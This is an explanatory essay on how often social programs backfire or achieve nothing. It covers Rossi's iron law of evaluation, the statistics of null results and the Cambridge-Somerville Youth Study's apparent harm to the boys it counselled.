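# How often social programs backfire, and how often they have no effect

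## What counts as a backfire, and what counts as no effect?

Social programs are organized attempts to improve some part of people's lives, such as mentoring for teenagers in trouble with the police, job training, parenting classes, and cash grants in poor villages. A program can succeed, make no difference, or backfire. It backfires when the outcome its designers wanted to improve turns out worse than it would have without the program.

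Anyone who plans to act on a social problem, whether teenage crime or a gradual loss of human influence to AI, is likely to hear that the remedy may make the problem worse. How seriously to take that warning depends on how often remedies backfire, compared with how often they help or do nothing. To count the cases, we first have to define each outcome, and several things that look like backfires are not.

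### A claim about frequency

*Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (Forrester 1971) warned that many government programs prove ineffective and that at times they "cause exactly the reverse of desired results." Jay Forrester, a management professor at MIT, built computer models of companies and later of cities. He argued that people usually understand their own part of a system but cannot work out in their heads how everyone's reactions will affect one another. So they choose policies that do little or make the problem worse, and when the problem grows they do more of the same. In his model of a city, four common remedies for poor districts (jobs for the unemployed, training, federal aid and low-cost housing) ranged from ineffective to harmful. Low-cost housing, for instance, drew in more poor people than the district had jobs for and took up land that employers could have used, so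 living standards fell.

This is a claim about frequency, because it holds that most remedies do little and some do the opposite of what people wanted. Forrester put no number on "at times", and later wrote in *The Next Great Frontier* that the actions people take as solutions are "often" the cause of their problems. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), traced the argument that reforms backfire from opponents of the French Revolution to critics of the welfare state, including Forrester. He thought perverse effects were unlikely to exist "to anything like the extent that is claimed", but he had no count either. He also summarized Forrester as holding that any attempt to improve society makes matters worse, which is a much stronger claim than "at times".

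Hirschman separated two objections that Forrester's paper treats as one: futility, the claim that a reform will not change underlying conditions, and perversity, the claim that it will move society in the wrong direction. A futile program wastes money and effort, while a perverse one also hurts the people it was meant to help. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022), a later paper on Hirschman's categories, finds that such objections are often speculation, though evidence sometimes supports them.

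Evaluations of actual programs can settle part of this dispute because they measure what happened to people. Forrester drew his conclusions about the four urban remedies from a model whose structure he had assumed. But most evaluations follow several hundred people for a few years, while Forrester's mechanism works through migration and land use across a whole city, and the damage often takes more than ten years to appear. A count of evaluated programs therefore tests his general claim about remedies better than it tests his account of cities.

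### What would have happened anyway

Suppose a town starts a mentoring program to prevent second arrests among teenagers with one prior arrest. Each teenager meets an adult mentor every week for a year. Two years later, the town checks police records and finds that 70 of the 200 mentored teenagers have a new arrest. The other 130 do not, so the coordinator reports a success rate of 65%.

That figure doesn't show what the mentoring did, since some of the 130 would have stayed out of trouble without it. The town needs an estimate of what would have happened to the same teenagers without mentors. *Program Evaluation* (2021), a glossary from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), defines an impact evaluation by this estimate, and GAO elsewhere uses the term "net impact" for the effect that such an evaluation measures. Nobody can observe the same teenager both with and without a mentor,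 so evaluators use a comparison group of other people as a stand-in.

Suppose the town also followed 200 similar teenagers who had no mentor, and 80 of them (40%) had a new arrest. The rate with mentoring was 35%, so the estimated net impact is a reduction of five percentage points, or ten teenagers out of 200. If only 50 of the comparison teenagers (25%) had a new arrest, the same program with the same 65% "success rate" would look like a backfire.

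People can also mistake a worsening problem for evidence that a program backfired. Forrester opened his paper by observing that the United States kept attacking its social problems "while the symptoms continue to worsen". Symptoms can worsen whether a program is harmful, useless, or helpful but outweighed by other causes. If arrests had doubled among unmentored teenagers over the period and risen by half among mentored ones, the program would have helped even though arrests rose. The Government of Canada therefore warns in an evaluation guide that studies of participants alone "virtually preclude any serious summative evaluation", meaning any serious verdict on whether a program worked.

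The comparison is reliable only if the two groups are similar to begin with. In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets a mentor. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and Program Evaluation* describes how researchers randomly assign people to a treatment group and a control group, run the program with the treatment group only, and then measure the average difference between the two. With random assignment, one group can still end up with more troubled teenagers than the other, but only by chance.

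A quasi-experiment uses a comparison group that was not chosen at random, such as teenagers in the next town or those who turned the offer down. This can make a program look better or worse than it is. A helpful program may appear to raise arrests if judges send the hardest cases to the mentors, and a useless or even harmful one may appear to lower arrests if the most motivated families volunteer. Evaluators can adjust for differences they have measured, such as age and school absences, but not directly for unmeasured ones.

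### How large, and how sure

Researchers measure program results in different units, so comparing them requires a common scale. The usual one is the standard deviation (SD), which describes how widely individuals spread around their average. If the unmentored teenagers missed 20 days of school a year on average and the mentored ones missed 18, with an SD of 10 days, the effect size is two days divided by ten, or 0.2 SD. For events that either happen or do not, such as an arrest, researchers often report an odds ratio. The odds of a new arrest are 70 to 130 with mentoring and 80 to 120 without it, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 0.81. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio above 1 would mean that mentored teenagers had higher odds of arrest.

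The five-point reduction is an estimate from 400 teenagers, and another draw of names would have given a somewhat different number. A confidence interval shows this uncertainty as a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. For the invented trial, the conventional 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 14.5 points to an increase of about 4.5. The data are therefore compatible with a program that prevents more than a third of new arrests or one that increases them.

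The interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant. If mentoring had no effect, about 30% of such trials would still show a gap of five points or more in either direction. By convention, researchers want that figure below 5% before they treat a gap as more than luck. A result that fails this test is a null result. People often report it as "the program had no effect", but it is more accurate to say that the trial did not rule out an effect of zero.

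Strong evidence of no effect requires a narrow interval around zero. If a trial with 10,000 teenagers in each group found that 40% of each group had new arrests, the interval would extend only about 1.4 points on either side of zero. A reader could then reasonably conclude that mentoring makes little difference to arrests. With 200 teenagers in each group, the same rates would give an interval of nearly ten points on either side, wide enough to include a serious backfire.

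### True effects and reported results

A trial's result does not always match the program's true effect. The true effect may be helpful, negligible or harmful, and the result may be significantly positive, not significant or significantly negative. Suppose 1,000 teams each ran the trial of 400 teenagers, and 40% of the teenagers would have a new arrest without mentoring. The table shows how many teams would get each result, for three possible true effects of mentoring. "Positive" means the mentored teenagers did better.

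| True effect of mentoring | Significantly positive | Not significant | Significantly negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful (40% falls to 35%) | 177 | 822 | 1 |
| None (stays at 40%) | 25 | 950 | 25 |
| Harmful (40% rises to 45%) | 1 | 827 | 172 |

The middle column has the largest figure in every row. In a trial of this size, a program that prevents one new arrest for every twenty teenagers would usually produce a null result, and so would a program that causes one. Estimating how many real null results come from harmful programs takes a further calculation, because the number depends on the mix of programs that researchers test.

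If each group had 2,000 teenagers instead, about 900 of the 1,000 teams would detect the helpful effect, and nearly as many would detect the harmful one.

In the row for no effect, 25 teams in 1,000 report significant harm from a program that does nothing. At that rate, 200 trials of such programs should produce about five apparent backfires by chance alone. So if a review includes only a few significant harms, few or none of them may be real.

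Even when mentoring truly helps, about 150 of every 1,000 teams that study it will find that the mentored teenagers did at least slightly worse, but only about one will find statistically significant harm. Statisticians call an estimate in the wrong direction a sign error. A reviewer who counts every estimate of harm, however small, as a backfire will include many sign errors.

The table covers only errors due to chance. However many teenagers take part, a result can still end up in the wrong column if the comparison group differs from the program group at the outset, or if mentors report offenses the police would otherwise have missed.

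### Harms that are not backfires

Hirschman counted an effect as perverse only if the policy moved its target in the opposite direction from the one intended. Falling short of the goal does not qualify, nor do unexpected costs or bad side effects. Health researchers make a similar distinction. Oxman, Chesire and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a framework of potential adverse effects of interventions*, call an effect "paradoxical" when it reverses the intended one. Their example is Achievement for All, a British school improvement program. A trial found no effect on some outcomes, including attendance, and adverse effects on academic ones such as progress in reading. Because one program can produce both a null result and a backfire, researchers need to decide in advance which outcome matters most if they want to count fairly.

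A side effect is a change in an outcome other than the one a program aims to improve. Critics of direct instruction, a highly structured way of teaching, argue that it may raise academic results as intended but reduce creativity. If they are right, a school might reject the method because of that harm, but the method has not backfired on its own aim. Evaluations are poorly suited to finding side effects because they mostly measure what the program set out to change. Oxman and colleagues reviewed 35 reports of quantitative studies on teaching laypeople to think critically about health, and found that only one had assessed a possible adverse effect.

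Unforeseen side effects are not always bad, as the sociologist Robert Merton pointed out in 1936 in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. For example, mentored teenagers might find summer jobs through their mentors, even though nobody planned it. Hirschman added that people forget such cases because welcome surprises create no problem to solve and so attract little attention. People who judge from memorable examples will therefore think unintended consequences are worse than they are.

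Some side effects work against a program's own goal without canceling its benefits. In Hirschman's example, drivers who wear seat belts may grow careless and cause some extra crashes, but total deaths are still unlikely to rise. A backfire depends on the sum of all the effects, so a plausible story about how a remedy could do harm does not establish one, even if the story is true. According to most local accounts, a 1936 land reform in Colombia had achieved the reverse of its purpose, because landowners responded by evicting the tenants it was supposed to help. After studying the historical record, Hirschman concluded that the law had accomplished several useful things.

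An average can also hide harm to some participants. Suppose that 50 of the 200 teenagers in each group were under 14, and that 15 of these younger teenagers had a new arrest in the mentored group, against 10 in the other. Among the older teenagers, 55 of those mentored and 70 of the others had a new arrest. Mentoring then lowered arrests overall but may have raised them among the youngest. If that increase were real, it would be a good reason to stop enrolling younger children. But a gap of five among so few could easily be luck, and a researcher who checks twenty subgroups of a useless program should expect about one significant difference by chance. The *Magenta Book*, the British Treasury's guidance on evaluation, treats the size of a policy's effect, its differences between groups, its unintended or negative impacts and its value for money as separate questions.

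Bad events during a program are even weaker evidence of a backfire. *Studying harms of interventions with an equity lens in randomized trials* points out that an "adverse event" need not be caused by the intervention. Seventy mentored teenagers had a new arrest, but so did eighty teenagers in the comparison group.

Wasting money is different from backfiring. If mentoring costs $3,000 per teenager and does nothing for 200 teenagers, the town has spent $600,000 that could have paid for something useful. *Practitioners' perspectives on unintended effects of illicit drug use prevention*, about Australian anti-drug advertising, classes this as an opportunity cost harm. The teenagers are no worse off than they would have been without mentors, though they may be worse off than if the town had spent the money on a better program.

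In many trials, the control group receives the usual services, so the meaning of a result also depends on what the program was compared with. If mentors replaced probation counselors, and the unmentored teenagers all still saw a counselor, a significantly negative result would show that mentoring did worse than counseling, but mentoring could still be better than nothing.

Estimates of how common harm is depend heavily on how harm is defined. Oxman and colleagues include waste among their categories of harm, so by their standard every program that costs money and achieves nothing is harmful. *Harms and Negative or Unintended Consequences of Social Prescribing*, a review of schemes that refer patients to community activities, defines harm to include all undesirable events associated with a program. Such broad definitions are useful for anticipating problems when designing a program, but a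 count based on them would be a poor measure of how often programs worsen the problem they were meant to solve.

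## What does Rossi's iron law say, and what did it rest on?

The best-known generalization about social programs is the iron law of evaluation. The American sociologist Peter Rossi first presented it around 1972, at a symposium on poverty research chaired by Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who later, as a senator, kept citing the law to federal officials. The name first appeared in print in Rossi (1978), *Issues in the Evaluation of Human Services Delivery*, an article about services that depend on personal contact, such as counseling. Rossi thought that the theories behind such services were often deficient, and that staff often changed the services so much that the intended effect disappeared.

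Rossi (1987) stated the law in full in *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules*: "The expected value of any net impact assessment of any large scale social program ..." An expected value is the average a statistician would predict before seeing any results. Rossi explained that, after twenty years of evaluations, the best guess about any program was that it would have no effect. He meant mainly programs run by an established government agency across a region or country, and he exempted small demonstrations and programs run by their designers.

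Rossi's stainless steel law says that "the better designed the impact assessment of a social program ..." He attributed this to selection. In weak evaluations, the estimated effect of a program includes the progress of people who were likely to improve anyway, an error that randomized trials avoid.

Rossi's last two laws were the brass law and the zinc law. Under the brass law, programs meant to change individuals are especially likely to have no impact. Under the zinc law, only programs that are likely to fail get evaluated. Rossi conceded that nobody could verify the zinc law, but he based it on a real pattern, which is that officials rarely pay to test something they are sure about. Nobody had rigorously evaluated Social Security's payments to the elderly, for instance, because they so plainly raised retired people's incomes. If evaluators mostly test doubtful programs, a count of evaluations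 will overstate how often programs in general fail.

The iron law's average of zero could mean that nearly all programs do nothing, or that helpful and harmful programs cancel each other out. Rossi's evidence supported the first explanation, since he reported that few evaluations had found any net impact. He mentioned harm in only one sentence, where he said that "a few evaluations" had shown effects opposite to the desired ones but did not name them. He wrote more about successes, saying that old-age pensions and Medicare had transformed the lives of older Americans. He also cited a review of psychotherapy trials, which found that patients ended up a third of a standard deviation better off than people without therapy.

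### Three ways to fail

Rossi traced most failures to program designers misunderstanding the problem, choosing the wrong intervention, or delivering a good intervention badly.

Rossi used prison rehabilitation as his example of a misunderstood problem. Many rehabilitation programs assumed that crime comes from disordered personalities. Rossi thought this theory had evidence behind it but was little use for policy, because crime rates had not risen and fallen with mass changes in Americans' personalities.

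A housing experiment showed how designers can pick the wrong intervention. It offered poor families a rent subsidy if they moved to homes that met technical standards. Few families moved. The designers had overlooked the cost of moving, and many families were content with homes that fell short of the standards.

Rossi cited group counseling in California prisons in the 1960s as an example of poor delivery. The prisons had guards lead the sessions and asked prisoners to speak frankly in front of them. The counseling did not change the prisoners' conduct in prison or their record on parole.

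Another of Rossi's examples of failed delivery comes closer to a backfire. In Baltimore, researchers gave released prisoners small payments for three months, and re-arrests fell by 8%. When state employment agencies in Texas and Georgia ran the same scheme, they paid people only while they were unemployed. Recipients stayed out of work longer than the comparison group, and the reduction in re-arrests disappeared. On his account, the money still helped, but the condition attached to it did enough harm to cancel the benefit.

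The other examples explain why a program might achieve nothing, but not why one would make things worse. For that to happen, something has to push people in the wrong direction.

### Rossi's second thoughts

In *The “Iron Law of Evaluation” Reconsidered*, Rossi (2003) called his old paper a source of "considerable embarrassment". He said the laws gave "the false impression that they rest on empirical data". He had formed a strong impression from reading many evaluations, but he had done no systematic count.

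By 2003 Rossi thought that the iron and stainless steel laws "cannot be taken seriously as originally stated", because credible evaluations had found effective programs. He still believed that most evaluations find no effect or a trivially small one, but he still had no figures to support this. Besharov (2024), in *Program Evaluation’s Path to Greater Policy Relevance*, describes the laws as a deliberate and humorous overstatement.

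Rossi also doubted most of the evidence that could be used to support such a law. He believed that small agencies and firms carried out the great majority of evaluations, usually with weak designs and too few participants. In his view, those studies could not show whether a program worked. So only the minority of trials that were rigorous can support or refute the law.

### What later counts found

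Others have since counted some of those trials. The Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, which promoted randomized trials in American government, reviewed those commissioned by the Education Department's research institute. A team at the Laura and John Arnold Foundation reported the result on its website, Straight Talk on Evidence, and added its own count of Labor Department trials. In another article, the team listed every large randomized trial that the federal government had commissioned of an entire program, such as Head Start preschools or the Job Corps, and found 13.

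Jon Baron and Isabel Sawhill had made a similar count in about 2010 for the ten most recent trials of large federal programs. The economist Jeffrey Liebman, a former federal budget official, cites it in Vital City's *When ‘Can’t Miss’ Programs Fail*.

Randall Brown, a veteran evaluator at the research firm Mathematica, judged in his *2020 Rossi Award Lecture* that the essence of the iron law still held (Brown, 2020). He based this on the experience of "legions of policy researchers" and, like Rossi, gave no overall tally. But he reported results for two groups of health programs that he and his colleagues had evaluated.

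| Source | Programs | Number in the count | Disappointing results | Definition of a disappointing result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight Talk on Evidence | Education, 2002–2013 | 90 | Close to 90% | Weak or no positive effects |
| Straight Talk on Evidence | Employment and training, 1992–2013 | Not given | About 75% | Weak or no positive effects |
| Straight Talk on Evidence | Entire federal programs, 1996–2017 | 13 | 11 | No significant positive effect on the main outcomes, or a small one that soon faded |
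| Vital City | Large federal programs, to about 2010 | 10 | 9 | Weak or no positive effects |
| Brown | Care coordination for Medicare patients, 2002–2008 | 9 | 5 | No clear reduction in hospital stays, even for high-risk patients |
| Brown | Health care innovation awards | 14 | 10 | No favorable effect on hospital stays, emergency visits or costs |

These figures fit Rossi's impression better than he might have expected, but the rows are not all independent evidence, because Baron and Sawhill's ten programs almost certainly overlap with the 13. The health figures are also more favorable to the programs than they appear. Only one of the nine Medicare programs had a significant effect when all patients were counted, not just high-risk ones, and evaluators could get trustworthy estimates for only 14 of the 39 programs that received innovation awards.

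The Teacher Incentive Fund is a typical case from the list of 13. The federal government spent $1.8 billion on it, largely for performance bonuses in schools with many disadvantaged students. In a trial of 138 schools, student scores after four years were about 0.04 SD higher where teachers could earn bonuses, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The one clear success was a National Guard residential program for high school dropouts. Three years later, its participants earned 20% more than the comparison group.

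None of these counts shows how many programs backfired. A program with "no significant positive effect" may have done nothing or done significant harm, because the analysts put both in the same category. The Straight Talk on Evidence team summed up the 11 disappointing programs by saying that participants did "little or no better" than others, which would be true even if some did worse. The category also includes programs that helped people for a while.

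### How an average of zero can hide harm

Suppose half of all programs improve their main outcome by 0.2 SD, which was two days a year in the earlier example of school absence, and the other half worsen it by the same amount. The average effect is zero, so the iron law holds exactly, even though half of the programs backfire.

Suppose researchers test 100 of these programs, each with 200 people in the program and 200 in a comparison group. About 26 trials would show a significant benefit, 26 would show significant harm, and 48 would show neither. An analyst who sorted the results into "positive" and "weak or no positive effects" would put 74 in the second group, almost the same share as in the Labor Department trials.

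A mix with no harmful programs would give almost the same figure. If a quarter of programs had large benefits and the rest had no effect, about 73 of 100 trials would fall into the "weak or no positive" group. Under the first mix, a government should be reluctant to launch a program without a trial, because the program would be as likely to hurt people as to help them, while under the second it would at worst waste money.

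The first mix is surely too pessimistic. If it were accurate, significant harm would be as common as significant benefit, and Rossi would hardly have written of "a few" cases after two decades of reading. But his "a few" is another impression, and a better answer needs a separate count of the significantly negative results.

### Why so many trials find nothing

Some trials are too small to detect a modest effect. Many of the other null results can be explained without assuming that the underlying idea is wrong.

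Some programs offer people very little. In Houston, police officers telephoned crime victims a week or so after the crime to ask how they were doing and to offer help. Most had lost property and wanted it back, but the police could seldom recover it, so the officers mainly referred them to other agencies. They reached about 230 victims in a year. These victims rated the police no differently from victims who got no call, which Rossi thought went without saying.

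In other trials the comparison group gets similar help. The law professor and economist Megan Stevenson gives an example in her review of crime and social policy trials, *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* (2023). In the national trial of Head Start, the federal preschool program, about a third of the children in the comparison group went to other preschools, so the trial provides little evidence on how Head Start compares with no preschool. Brown describes a care coordination program that kept patients out of the hospital for six years and then seemed to stop working when it expanded. Its patients were doing as well as ever, but ordinary care had improved and the comparison group had caught up.

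Brown suspects something similar in a much larger case. Comprehensive Primary Care Plus, a federal effort to reform family medicine, covered nearly 3,000 practices and 3 million Medicare patients. After two years it had made little or no difference to costs or hospital stays. A small sample can't explain that result, but the evaluators found at least 13 other programs in the comparison areas that were also trying to reduce health spending.

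Delivery is often uneven, too. A Chicago program that taught teenagers to slow down and think before reacting cut arrests for violent crime by 45–50% in its first trial, but its effect on later groups was close to zero. Stevenson reports that the researchers thought the quality of the counselors might have declined as the program grew. Variation between sites can also lower the average effect. The Straight Talk on Evidence team thinks it likely that some Head Start centers were effective but that "ineffective or even harmful" ones diluted their impact. If so, a program could show no effect nationally and still backfire in some places.

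Finally, effects fade. Early Head Start, which serves families with infants and toddlers, had improved children's language and social development by age five, but no significant effects remained by age ten. The Job Corps raised young people's earnings, but only for several years. How much this matters depends partly on values. Wheeler (2024), in *Some things work*, argues that doing one good thing is not in vain just because the good doesn't last. A program that gave a family five better years helped them, even if the final report shows no effect.

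Researchers' choice of outcomes makes fading more visible. A subsidized job obviously raises employment while it lasts, so few people would run a trial to prove it. Researchers instead test whether participants are still working two years later or commit fewer crimes. Null results are therefore concentrated among long-term and indirect outcomes.

### Does social life absorb interventions?

Stevenson offers a more general explanation. Her main evidence is a survey of 122 randomized trials from five decades of crime research, each with at least 100 participants. Only 29 of them (24%) found a significant effect in the desired direction. The estimate was in the desired direction in 77 trials (63%), including those 29, and showed no difference or was in the wrong direction in the other 45. These figures don't show how many of the 45 found significant harm.

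She adds that programs that succeed once rarely succeed when they are tried again. One of the exceptions Rossi had listed was an experiment in Minneapolis, where arresting people accused of domestic violence led to fewer repeat incidents than giving them advice or ordering them to leave. Researchers repeated the experiment six times and found a significant benefit only once. Project HOPE, in Hawaii, gave people on probation a short, certain and immediate punishment for each violation, such as a night in jail. Drug use and incarceration fell sharply, and at least 160 other places adopted the approach within a few years. Later trials at five sites found no detectable improvement over ordinary probation. Summer jobs for teenagers are among the few programs that have reduced trouble with the law in several cities, though participants did not later earn more or do better in school.

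Stevenson concludes that social life is full of "stabilizers", forces that return people to the path they were already on. She compares a job program to pushing an orange up the side of a bowl. The orange rolls back when the pushing stops. She thinks "cascades", in which a small push sets off a chain of lasting improvements, are rare. She limits the claim to the modest, separable changes that researchers can test, and says it does not cover medicine or the reform of whole systems.

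Stevenson's count does not show that programs in general do nothing. If none of the 122 had any effect, about three would have produced a significant benefit by chance. Producing 29 by chance would take more than 1,100 trials, with nearly all the failures unpublished. Researchers picking their most favorable outcomes could explain some of the gap between three and 29, but probably not most of it. With trials that have only a 40% chance of detecting a useful effect, one would see a 24% success rate if a little over half of the programs worked. Stevenson argues that low power cannot explain the pattern, because even such trials should succeed 40% of the time, but this assumes that every program works.

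The stabilizers also explain less than they first appear to. Stevenson says she is restating her findings in more abstract terms. High failure rates are also common outside social policy. According to Straight Talk on Evidence, 80–90% of some 13,000 trials at Google and Microsoft reportedly found no significant effect, and in several fields of medicine later trials have overturned 50–80% of promising early results. Perhaps most new ideas are no better than what people already do, whether or not social forces counteract them.

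Vital City, an urban policy magazine, published a set of replies to Stevenson, and several writers accepted her reading of the trials. *The Hubris of Social Scientists* calls her core claim correct and agrees that it extends beyond criminal justice. *It's Hard to Change People* largely agrees, but adds that changing people's surroundings is easier, which recalls Rossi's brass law. Stevenson herself mentions recent trials in which cleaning up vacant lots and improving street lighting reduced crime, although nobody had yet repeated them.

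Others, writing in Vital City, thought she had drawn the wrong lesson. *The Precautionary Principle* calls her position "fundamentally flawed" and objects that experienced practitioners, not academics acting as engineers, develop most of the programs that get tested. *Data In, Garbage Out* urges humility about how well hard data can test programs, as well as about the programs themselves. *Causal Research* recommends faster trials in more places to find out why a program that succeeds in one city fails in another.

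Liebman's article also starts from the disappointing record. He finds it striking that even the most admired programs now fail, and cites a South Carolina trial of the Nurse-Family Partnership, a home visiting program near the top of most lists of proven interventions. But he wants funders to ask why a trial found no effect before they cut off the money. The earlier successes may have been flukes, the world may have changed, the staff may not have delivered the program, or the trial may have missed a real effect. He would also give a third group in each trial cash equal to the program's cost, because he thinks cash will often prove the better use of the money. He shares Stevenson's interest in larger reforms, even where researchers would have to judge them by weaker methods. In Vital City he writes that discovering one program that works could be worth 50 attempts.

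That advice is sound only if the other 49 attempts do little damage. Stevenson's account gives some reason to think so, although she does not draw this inference herself. Forces that return people to their old path after a helpful program should also do so after a harmful one, so backfires would tend to be small or brief. Her argument fits what Hirschman calls futility, the claim that programs change little, rather than perversity, the claim that they make the problem worse.

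She does warn that trials too imprecise to rule out small gains cannot rule out small losses either, and that a series of modest reforms could "just as easily" lead in the wrong direction. Her own figures suggest that this is too gloomy. The estimates were favorable in 77 trials and unfavorable in 45, and a split that uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if programs were as likely to do harm as good. Some unfavorable trials may have gone unpublished, which would make the true split more even.

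## Did the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study harm the boys it tried to help?

Rossi wrote that a few evaluations had found effects opposite to the desired ones, but he named none. One of the two best-known candidates is the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, an American experiment from the 1930s and 1940s that gave boys a steady adult friend to try to keep them out of crime. Thirty years after it ended, the men who had received this help seemed worse off than those who had not. The help was generous and lasted for years, so if it did harm, good intentions and hard work do little to prevent a backfire.

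The records show fairly clearly that the program did not achieve what its founder hoped, but they are much less clear on whether it harmed the boys.

### How the experiment worked

Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician and professor of social ethics at Harvard, began planning the study in 1935. He was appalled by research showing that 80% of the men from one Massachusetts reformatory had offended again, and he wanted to reach boys before they ended up in court. According to *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022), a history of the study by its current research team, schools, churches, welfare agencies and the police referred 1,953 boys from working-class areas of Cambridge and Somerville, Massachusetts. A committee chose boys who showed early signs of trouble, such as truancy, petty theft and, among kindergartners, temper tantrums. To avoid labeling the participants as delinquents,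 it also chose a similar number whom teachers rated as average.

Psychologists rated the boys on 142 characteristics, including physical health and the father's occupation, and used the ratings to form 325 pairs of similar boys. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair would get a counselor. The boys were 5 to 13 years old when the program started in June 1939.

Staff made far fewer tosses than this description suggests. The criminologist Denise Gottfredson reports that they tossed separately for only 12 pairs (Gottfredson (2010), in *Deviancy training*). They arranged most of the other pairs in about 45 sets, each with two columns of boys, and used a single toss per set to decide which column entered the program. They skipped the toss for eight pairs because they were in a hurry to begin, and they put brothers in the same group. With fewer tosses, the groups are more likely to differ by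 chance. If staff tended to list the more troubled boy of each pair first, for example, 57 tosses would be more likely than 325 to divide the more troubled boys unevenly between the groups.

Cabot called the treatment "directed friendship". Paid counselors, most of them trained social workers, visited each boy about twice a month for an average of 5.5 years. They took the boys on trips, encouraged them to go to church and advised their parents. *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program* (McCord, 1981) reports that more than half of the boys were tutored, over 100 received medical or psychiatric care, and almost half went to summer camp. The control group received no special services.

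In 1942 wartime shortages, including gasoline rationing, forced the staff to cut their caseloads. They dropped 72 boys from the program and the 72 matched controls from the study, which left 253 pairs. Staff chose which pairs to drop by looking only at the boys in the program. Gottfredson reports that they dropped boys with "relatively few needs" and kept all the difficult ones. (The *Cohort Profile* gives other criteria, such as how cooperative a boy was and how far away his family had moved.) So a boy who was doing well with his counselor left the study, while a control who was doing well stayed unless his match was too. This would make the program look worse than it was.

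After most of these cuts, the study's researchers compared the two groups on 20 characteristics measured before treatment. None of the differences was statistically significant, but Gottfredson noticed that 19 of the 20 favored the controls. Twenty unrelated measures would split that unevenly by chance only about four times in 100,000. But these measures were surely related, which makes chance a more plausible explanation. For example, a boy whom psychologists rate as aggressive is also likely to get a poor rating for accepting authority. Whatever the cause, the controls seem to have started with a small advantage, and every follow-up after the first used these 253 pairs.

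### What the follow-ups found

Researchers have traced the participants four times. The table gives the main comparisons.

| Follow-up | Ages | Outcome | Program group | Control group | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 14–22 | Had appeared in court | 96 of 325 | 92 of 325 | No |
| 1956 | 22–30 | Convicted of a serious crime | 107 of 253 | 95 of 253 | No |
| 1975–76 | 42–50 | Two or more crimes, among men with a criminal record | 78% | 67% | Yes |
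| 1975–79 | 45–53 | Serious crime, early death or serious diagnosis | 42% | 32% | Yes |
| 2016–18 | 84–92 | Had died | 220 of 235 | 210 of 235 | No |

In 1948 the program's director, Edwin Powers, and his colleague Helen Witmer checked court records for all 325 original pairs. The program boys had faced more charges than the control boys (264 against 216), but fewer had gone to institutions for older offenders (8 against 15). The share who had appeared in court was about one percentage point higher among the program boys, with a confidence interval from roughly six points lower to eight points higher. This is the study's fairest comparison of crime because it includes the pairs that staff dropped in 1942. But the 72 program boys in those pairs had lost their counselors early, which would have diluted any benefit or harm.

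William and Joan McCord, who by then directed the study, repeated the exercise in 1956 with the 253 remaining pairs. Slightly more men in the program group had been convicted of a serious crime, but the group had fewer convictions in total (315 against 344). About 10% of all the men had become alcoholics, and the two groups did not differ significantly. Eleven years after it ended, the program had produced two null results.

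Joan McCord came back to the study in 1975 as its sole director. Her team first located 480 of the 506 men and later found another 14. Two-thirds of the program men who replied to her questionnaire thought the program had helped them, in some cases by keeping them out of trouble. The official records did not support this belief. According to Gottfredson's summary of McCord's first report, published in 1978, equal numbers of men in the program and control groups had a criminal conviction, and 9.5% of each group had died. Similar shares had been treated for alcoholism (7% of the program group and 8% of the controls), and 8.3% of each group had been treated in a mental hospital for other conditions.

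But wherever McCord found a difference, the program group was worse off. Program men who had committed one crime were more likely to have committed another. Those who had died were on average six years younger at death than the controls who had died. Those who had been in mental hospitals had more serious diagnoses than the controls who had. Slightly fewer than half of each group returned questionnaires, in which program men reported more alcoholism and stress-related illness. Of them, 29% had white-collar or professional jobs, compared with 43% of the controls.

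In her 1981 paper, McCord combined several of these outcomes into one measure. She counted a man's outcome as undesirable if he had been convicted of a serious crime, had died before age 35, or had been diagnosed with alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression. By this measure, 42% of the program group had an undesirable outcome, compared with 32% of the controls.

The findings were unwelcome. In 1978 one newspaper asked whether youth counseling did "more harm than good", and Northeastern University's *This researcher faced pushback* describes hostile phone calls and people yelling at McCord in public. The study became criminologists' standard example of an iatrogenic effect, meaning harm that the treatment itself causes.

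### How strong is the evidence of harm?

McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, so some of the differences could be luck. Welsh and colleagues list seven outcomes on which the men who had been in the program did significantly worse. Northeastern University, where the study is now based, reports none on which they did better. If chance alone produces 25 findings of harm per 1,000 comparisons, it would take about 280 comparisons to produce seven, and McCord probably made far fewer.

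This calculation overstates the strength of her findings, though, because it treats the seven outcomes as unrelated. A man who drinks heavily is also more likely to fall ill, get arrested and lose a good job. If the program group happened to contain more boys who would have become heavy drinkers anyway, that could have produced several of the seven differences.

The finding about repeat offending is open to doubt because it compares only the men who later broke the law. The program may have affected who those men were, so the coin tosses, which were meant to make the full groups comparable, could not ensure that the offenders were comparable too. It would be fairer to count repeat offenders among everyone in each group. Suppose, for illustration, that 150 men in each group had a criminal record. Then 117 program men and about 100 controls would be repeat offenders. That difference is statistically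 significant among offenders alone. Among all 253 men in each group, it is 46% against 40%, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time.

Later researchers have also criticized McCord for ignoring the matched pairs in her 1978 report. She compared the two groups as wholes, and when she could not find a man, she kept his match in the analysis. Zimmerman, Welsh and Zane, who set out to reanalyze her data on offending, argue that she should have removed the match too. Keeping him would skew the comparison if the men missing from one group differed from those missing from the other. This can't have mattered much, because she was missing only 12 program men and 14 controls, and her 1981 analysis of 241 complete pairs still found the program group worse off.

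That leaves the ten-point gap from 1981 as the best evidence of harm. By a rough calculation, its confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 18.5 points, and luck alone would produce a gap of that size about 2% of the time. The gap amounts to about 25 men. For the cuts of 1942 to explain all of it, the 72 controls who left the study would need to have had 25 more bad outcomes than the 72 program boys who left with them, a difference of 35 percentage points. A difference that large is hard to believe, because psychologists had matched the boys so carefully.

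A smaller difference is easy to believe. Suppose 30% of the departing controls turned out badly but only 20% of the departing program boys did, because staff had picked those boys for doing well. Removing them would add about three points to the gap among the remaining pairs. The other seven points would not be statistically significant. A modest bias and chance could together explain McCord's result, although neither is likely to explain it alone.

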